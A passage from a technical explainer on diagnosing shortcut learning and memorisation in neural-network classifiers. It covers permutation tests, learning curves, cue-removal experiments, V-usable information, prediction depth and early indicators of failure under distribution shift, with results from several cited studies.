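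This comparison doesn't show that the new source contains label signal. Its labels may be wrong, or doctors there may define the disease differently. Training a network on part of the new source can help determine whether it contains that signal.

### Shuffled labels

A permutation test compares accuracy on the true labels with accuracy after the labels are shuffled among the examples. Shuffling keeps the inputs and the label frequencies the same but breaks any connection between inputs and labels. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes two versions. The first keeps the classifier fixed and shuffles only the validation labels, which tests whether that classifier does better than chance. The second trains a new classifier on each set of shuffled labels, which tests whether the training method can learn any classifier that does better than chance.

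The p-value is the share of all runs, including the one with true labels, that do at least as well as the run with true labels. With 19 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/20 = 0.05. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) shuffles labels between groups of examples, so the number of groups also limits how small the p-value can be. Six groups, three for each label, allow only 20 arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 0.05 however many examples each group contains.

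Retraining on shuffled labels also corrects for quirks of the validation method. The test in *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) leaves out one example at a time and trains on the rest. With 20 examples of each label, leaving one out makes the other label more common in the training set. A classifier that always predicts the most common training label is then wrong every time. Its 0% accuracy looks like the result of a shortcut that reverses on the validation data, but shuffled labels also give 0%, so the test correctly finds no effect.

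A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that inputs and labels are independent. It doesn't distinguish a shortcut from the intended feature. For example, a pneumonia detector that recognises the hospital would also get a small p-value. *Beyond Perfect Scores* takes a small p-value to reflect a "generalizable signal", an interpretation that is justified only for data from the same source.

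A large p-value means little by itself, because it can occur when the labels carry no information, when the network has memorised noise, or when the network has received no usable gradient. The network for division modulo 97 would also produce one if tested after 10,000 steps.

### More data

Adding training data helps to tell whether a network does poorly on new data because it memorised noise or because the labels carry no information. With more examples, the earlier linear classifier went from near chance to high accuracy on new data. It would have stayed at 50% if the labels had been uninformative. One can run a similar test without collecting more data by training on a tenth, a third and all of the examples and checking whether accuracy on new data rises.

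A flat curve of accuracy against the amount of training data is weaker evidence than a rising one. In the grokking experiments, networks trained on less than a certain amount of data did not generalise within the allotted steps, so a curve measured only in that range would have been flat. Varying the training time as well therefore helps. Accuracy on a new source needs a separate curve, because more data from the training source can leave a shortcut in place or even strengthen it.

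### Removing a suspected cue

Removing a suspected shortcut from the test examples shows whether the network depends on it. In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on pairs of pictures, one above the other, either of which was enough to predict the label. The pictures came from CIFAR-10 (photographs), Fashion-MNIST (clothes), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They treated the upper picture as the shortcut and then blanked it out.

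| Cue | Intended feature | Cue present | Cue blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Clothes | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Digits | Clothes | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Photographs | Japanese characters | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Digits | Japanese characters | 99.97% | 50.48% |
| Photographs | Digits | 99.74% | 99.5% |
| White patch on characters | Digits | 99.97% | 68.78% |

The network did not use the cue when the cue was harder to learn than the intended feature, and generally relied on it when it was easier. The last row is less clear because its four runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

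The lower pictures may still have held signal, even though accuracy was about 50% in two rows. To check, one has to train a new network without the cue, as well as remove the cue at test time. Blanking out half an image also produces an unfamiliar input, which may itself lower accuracy. Swapping in the cue from another example, as Shah and colleagues did, avoids this.

Sometimes the existing data include cases both with and without the brittle feature. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain on an X-ray indicates the diagnosis. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs. Its AUROC was 0.94 when the sick patients had a drain and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both cases. The AUROC of 0.74 shows that the network had also learned something besides the drains. The drains probably don't explain the whole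 gap, because patients who need one may have a more visible collapse.

Testing whether the network relies on the cue requires removing it, even if a probe can find the cue in the network's activations. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) points out that a probe may accurately decode information from a late layer even when that information has no effect on the output. Information can also affect the output before a linear probe can decode it.

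### Trying a different learner

A very simple classifier can help detect a shortcut that nobody suspected. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) argues that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution that works everywhere. If a small network does nearly as well as a large one on such a problem, both may have learned a shortcut.

When a simple model scores almost as well as a large one, the large one may be relying on a brittle feature. On coloured digits, a linear classifier came within 3 percentage points of a ResNet-56, which scored 99.9% but fell to 38.4% without the colours. This sign is less clear on Tiny ImageNet images with a planted texture. The simple network scored 70.1% and the large one 88.0%, a gap that might not have raised suspicion, yet the large network scored only 41.4% on ordinary images. A high score from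 a simple model can also be a false alarm, because a linear classifier is right on roughly nine in ten ordinary handwritten digits.

The small network can also help to find the affected examples. Dagaev and colleagues added a coloured line to 30% of the images in pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and scored every image by how likely a network was to misclassify it. Using the small network's scores, they could distinguish images with the line from those without it with 91.5% accuracy. The large network's scores gave 70.0% accuracy, the same as answering "no line" every time. The large network had presumably learned to classify nearly all the training images, with or without the line, so its scores no longer distinguished the two groups.

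If a more capable learner does well on same-distribution validation data where the first network was at chance, the data contain label signal, as Gaussian elimination shows for parity. Retraining the last layer on balanced examples is a similar test for shifted data. If every learner fails, the labels may be uninformative, there may be too little data, or the learners may be unsuited to the rule.

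### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of models, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average of −log₂ f(y|x) that any model f in V can achieve, where f(y|x) is the probability that f gives to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for models that ignore the input. The usable information, or V-information, is

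I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

For two equally common labels, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the best model in V always gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, H_V(Y|X) is 0.32 bits, so 0.68 bits are usable. If V contains every possible model, usable information equals mutual information. When the label is the parity of two or more positions, usable information is 0 bits for linear classifiers and 1 bit for a family that includes the parity rule.

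Processing an input can increase its usable information about the label, but not its mutual information with the label. For example, decrypting a message makes the label much easier to predict without adding any mutual information. Similarly, a network's representation can contain much information about the label in a highly nonlinear form but little that a simple model can use, according to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026).

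By definition, usable information depends on what the models in V can represent, not on what training finds. A two-layer network can represent the parity rule, so the usable information for a family of such networks is the full 1 bit. But gradient descent would fail to find the rule, so an estimate of usable information from the trained network would be close to 0 on new examples.

On the training examples, the error goes the other way. A network that has memorised random labels appears to have found a full bit. Xu and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N examples is off by no more than

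4R + 2B · √(2 ln(1/δ)/N),

where B limits the size of the models' log-probabilities and R measures how well the family can fit random noise. This guarantee is useful for simple families. For a network large enough to memorise all N examples, R is so large that the guarantee says almost nothing, and one should estimate on held-out data. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) also warns that estimates may be inaccurate when a data set is too small, and finds that test accuracy on a collection of sentence pairs tracks usable information only loosely.

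A shortcut counts as usable information too. In the X-ray experiment, the network's remaining uncertainty H_V(Y|X) was 0.12 when all the sick patients had chest drains and 0.23 when none did. *Data Checklist* (2024) proposes tests that condition out a suspected attribute Z, by measuring

H_V(Y|Z) − H_V(Y|X, Z),

the usable information that the input adds to Z. If the result is large, the input contains label signal beyond the suspected shortcut. A result of 0 is ambiguous. In the earlier example of stars and moons, shape would add nothing to location, although only shape would have worked on images with a new layout.

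### Prediction depth

The layer at which a network's answer stops changing can help to distinguish memorisation from a shortcut. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, find it as follows:

1. At each layer, take the 30 training examples whose activations are most similar to those of the example in question.
2. Let these neighbours vote on its label.
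3. Find the first layer from which the vote agrees with the network's final answer at every later layer. This is the prediction depth.

In networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised, the early layers grouped mislabelled images with their original class, and only later layers grouped them with the wrong label. Memorised examples therefore tend to have a large prediction depth. Across 250 networks trained on different parts of the data, predictions with a small depth were more consistent and more often correct.

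Late layers can turn a correct classification into a wrong one. Baldock and colleagues selected the 100 images that were hardest to classify when held out for validation but easy to fit when included in training. The complete network classified 25% of these correctly, while the vote at layer 4 classified 98% correctly. They chose the images partly by how the network processed them, so the gain would be much smaller on ordinary images.

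When a network learns an easy shortcut, its predictions settle in early layers, so their depth is small. Murali and colleagues added a white patch to KMNIST images, at a different position for each of the ten classes. The average depth fell from about 5 layers to 1, and the network classified only about 8% of characters correctly when the patch was absent, compared with 98% for a network trained without it. In the X-ray network, which had more than a hundred layers, many predictions settled at layers 4 and 40, and heat maps showed that the early layers responded to chest drains and other irrelevant marks. These peaks were visible after one epoch, but the accuracy curves showed no comparable sign of the problem.

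A small depth can also mean that the task is easy, so interpreting it requires an independent estimate of the task's difficulty. Murali and colleagues used familiar data sets for comparison. They had a further reason to suspect a shortcut in detecting collapsed lungs, because radiologists find that task difficult. The data sets they tested for shortcuts all had a known or strongly suspected one, so their results don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

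The method may also miss complicated shortcuts. In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) combined prediction depth with a measure of the difference between distributions to locate shortcuts in medical-imaging networks. They found that the depth at which a shortcut appears correlates with its visual complexity, so looking only at the first layers would not be enough.

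*ShortcutProbe* (2025) learns a set of directions in a network's activations that should cover the network's shortcuts, without anyone having to name the cue in advance. More directions can represent more kinds of shortcut, but they may also include irrelevant information.

### Early indicators of failure under shift

A network may not rely on a shortcut at first. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained very small networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in images with a coloured corner pixel that always matched the label. In many runs, accuracy on images with and without the pixel rose together for a while, then diverged.

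A logistic regression was trained to predict this separation from the training source alone. It used nine quantities from the last 100 steps, including the loss, the network's confidence and the size of its gradients, to predict whether a lasting gap of more than 5 points would appear within the next 200 steps. On balanced test sets, where guessing gives 50%, it was right 71% to 74% of the time. In runs without an observed gap, it raised a false alarm at about 3% of the steps.

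Recent history helped the predictor more than the current values did. With only the current values, the predictor was right 61% to 63% of the time and raised false alarms at 75% to 82% of the steps. On a fully connected network, it was only 58% accurate when it used all nine quantities, though measures of confidence and uncertainty transferred better.

This is an early result, and every run contained the same shortcut. Monin therefore shows that one can partly predict when a known kind of failure will appear, but not that the predictor can detect whether a data set has a shortcut. The selection also excluded runs in which the gap appeared too early.

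Shortcuts also don't always appear in the same order. In the X-ray network the suspicious peaks came first, while in many of Monin's runs the gap appeared late. In the coloured-digit experiments that Li and colleagues model with evolutionary game theory, networks learned colour quickly, but shape later became dominant. A check at one point in training could therefore miss a shortcut or flag one that the network later stops relying on.

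Another recent indicator is roughly how many directions the activations for each class of image occupy, which Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues measured in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. For each of 20 network designs, they compared two published sets of weights trained on ImageNet and predicted which set would do better on nine other image datasets after training a new last layer. Networks that compressed each class into too few directions tended to do worse. Predictions from the geometry were right in 73.02% of cases, while picking the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37.22%.

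The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, so ordinary accuracy was also informative, but in reverse. Picking the less accurate set would have been right about 63% of the time, so the geometry's advantage is closer to 10 points than 36. The new collections also had different classes, so this tested transfer to new tasks, not shortcuts. Chou and colleagues leave a rigorous connection with shortcut learning to future work.

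### Labels that only look random

A classifier that works on new examples is good evidence that the inputs carry signal about the labels, but no practical test can prove that signal is absent. Suppose someone generates labels with a pseudorandom function, which computes each label from the input and a short secret key. Anyone with the key can predict every label, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical algorithm can distinguish the labels from coin flips without it.

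In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the inputs then contain full information about the labels, but almost none that is usable by any practical family of models. Permutation tests, larger samples and other learners would all give the same results as for coin-flip labels. Any practical test that certified that coin-flip labels contain no signal would therefore wrongly certify the same for the pseudorandom labels.
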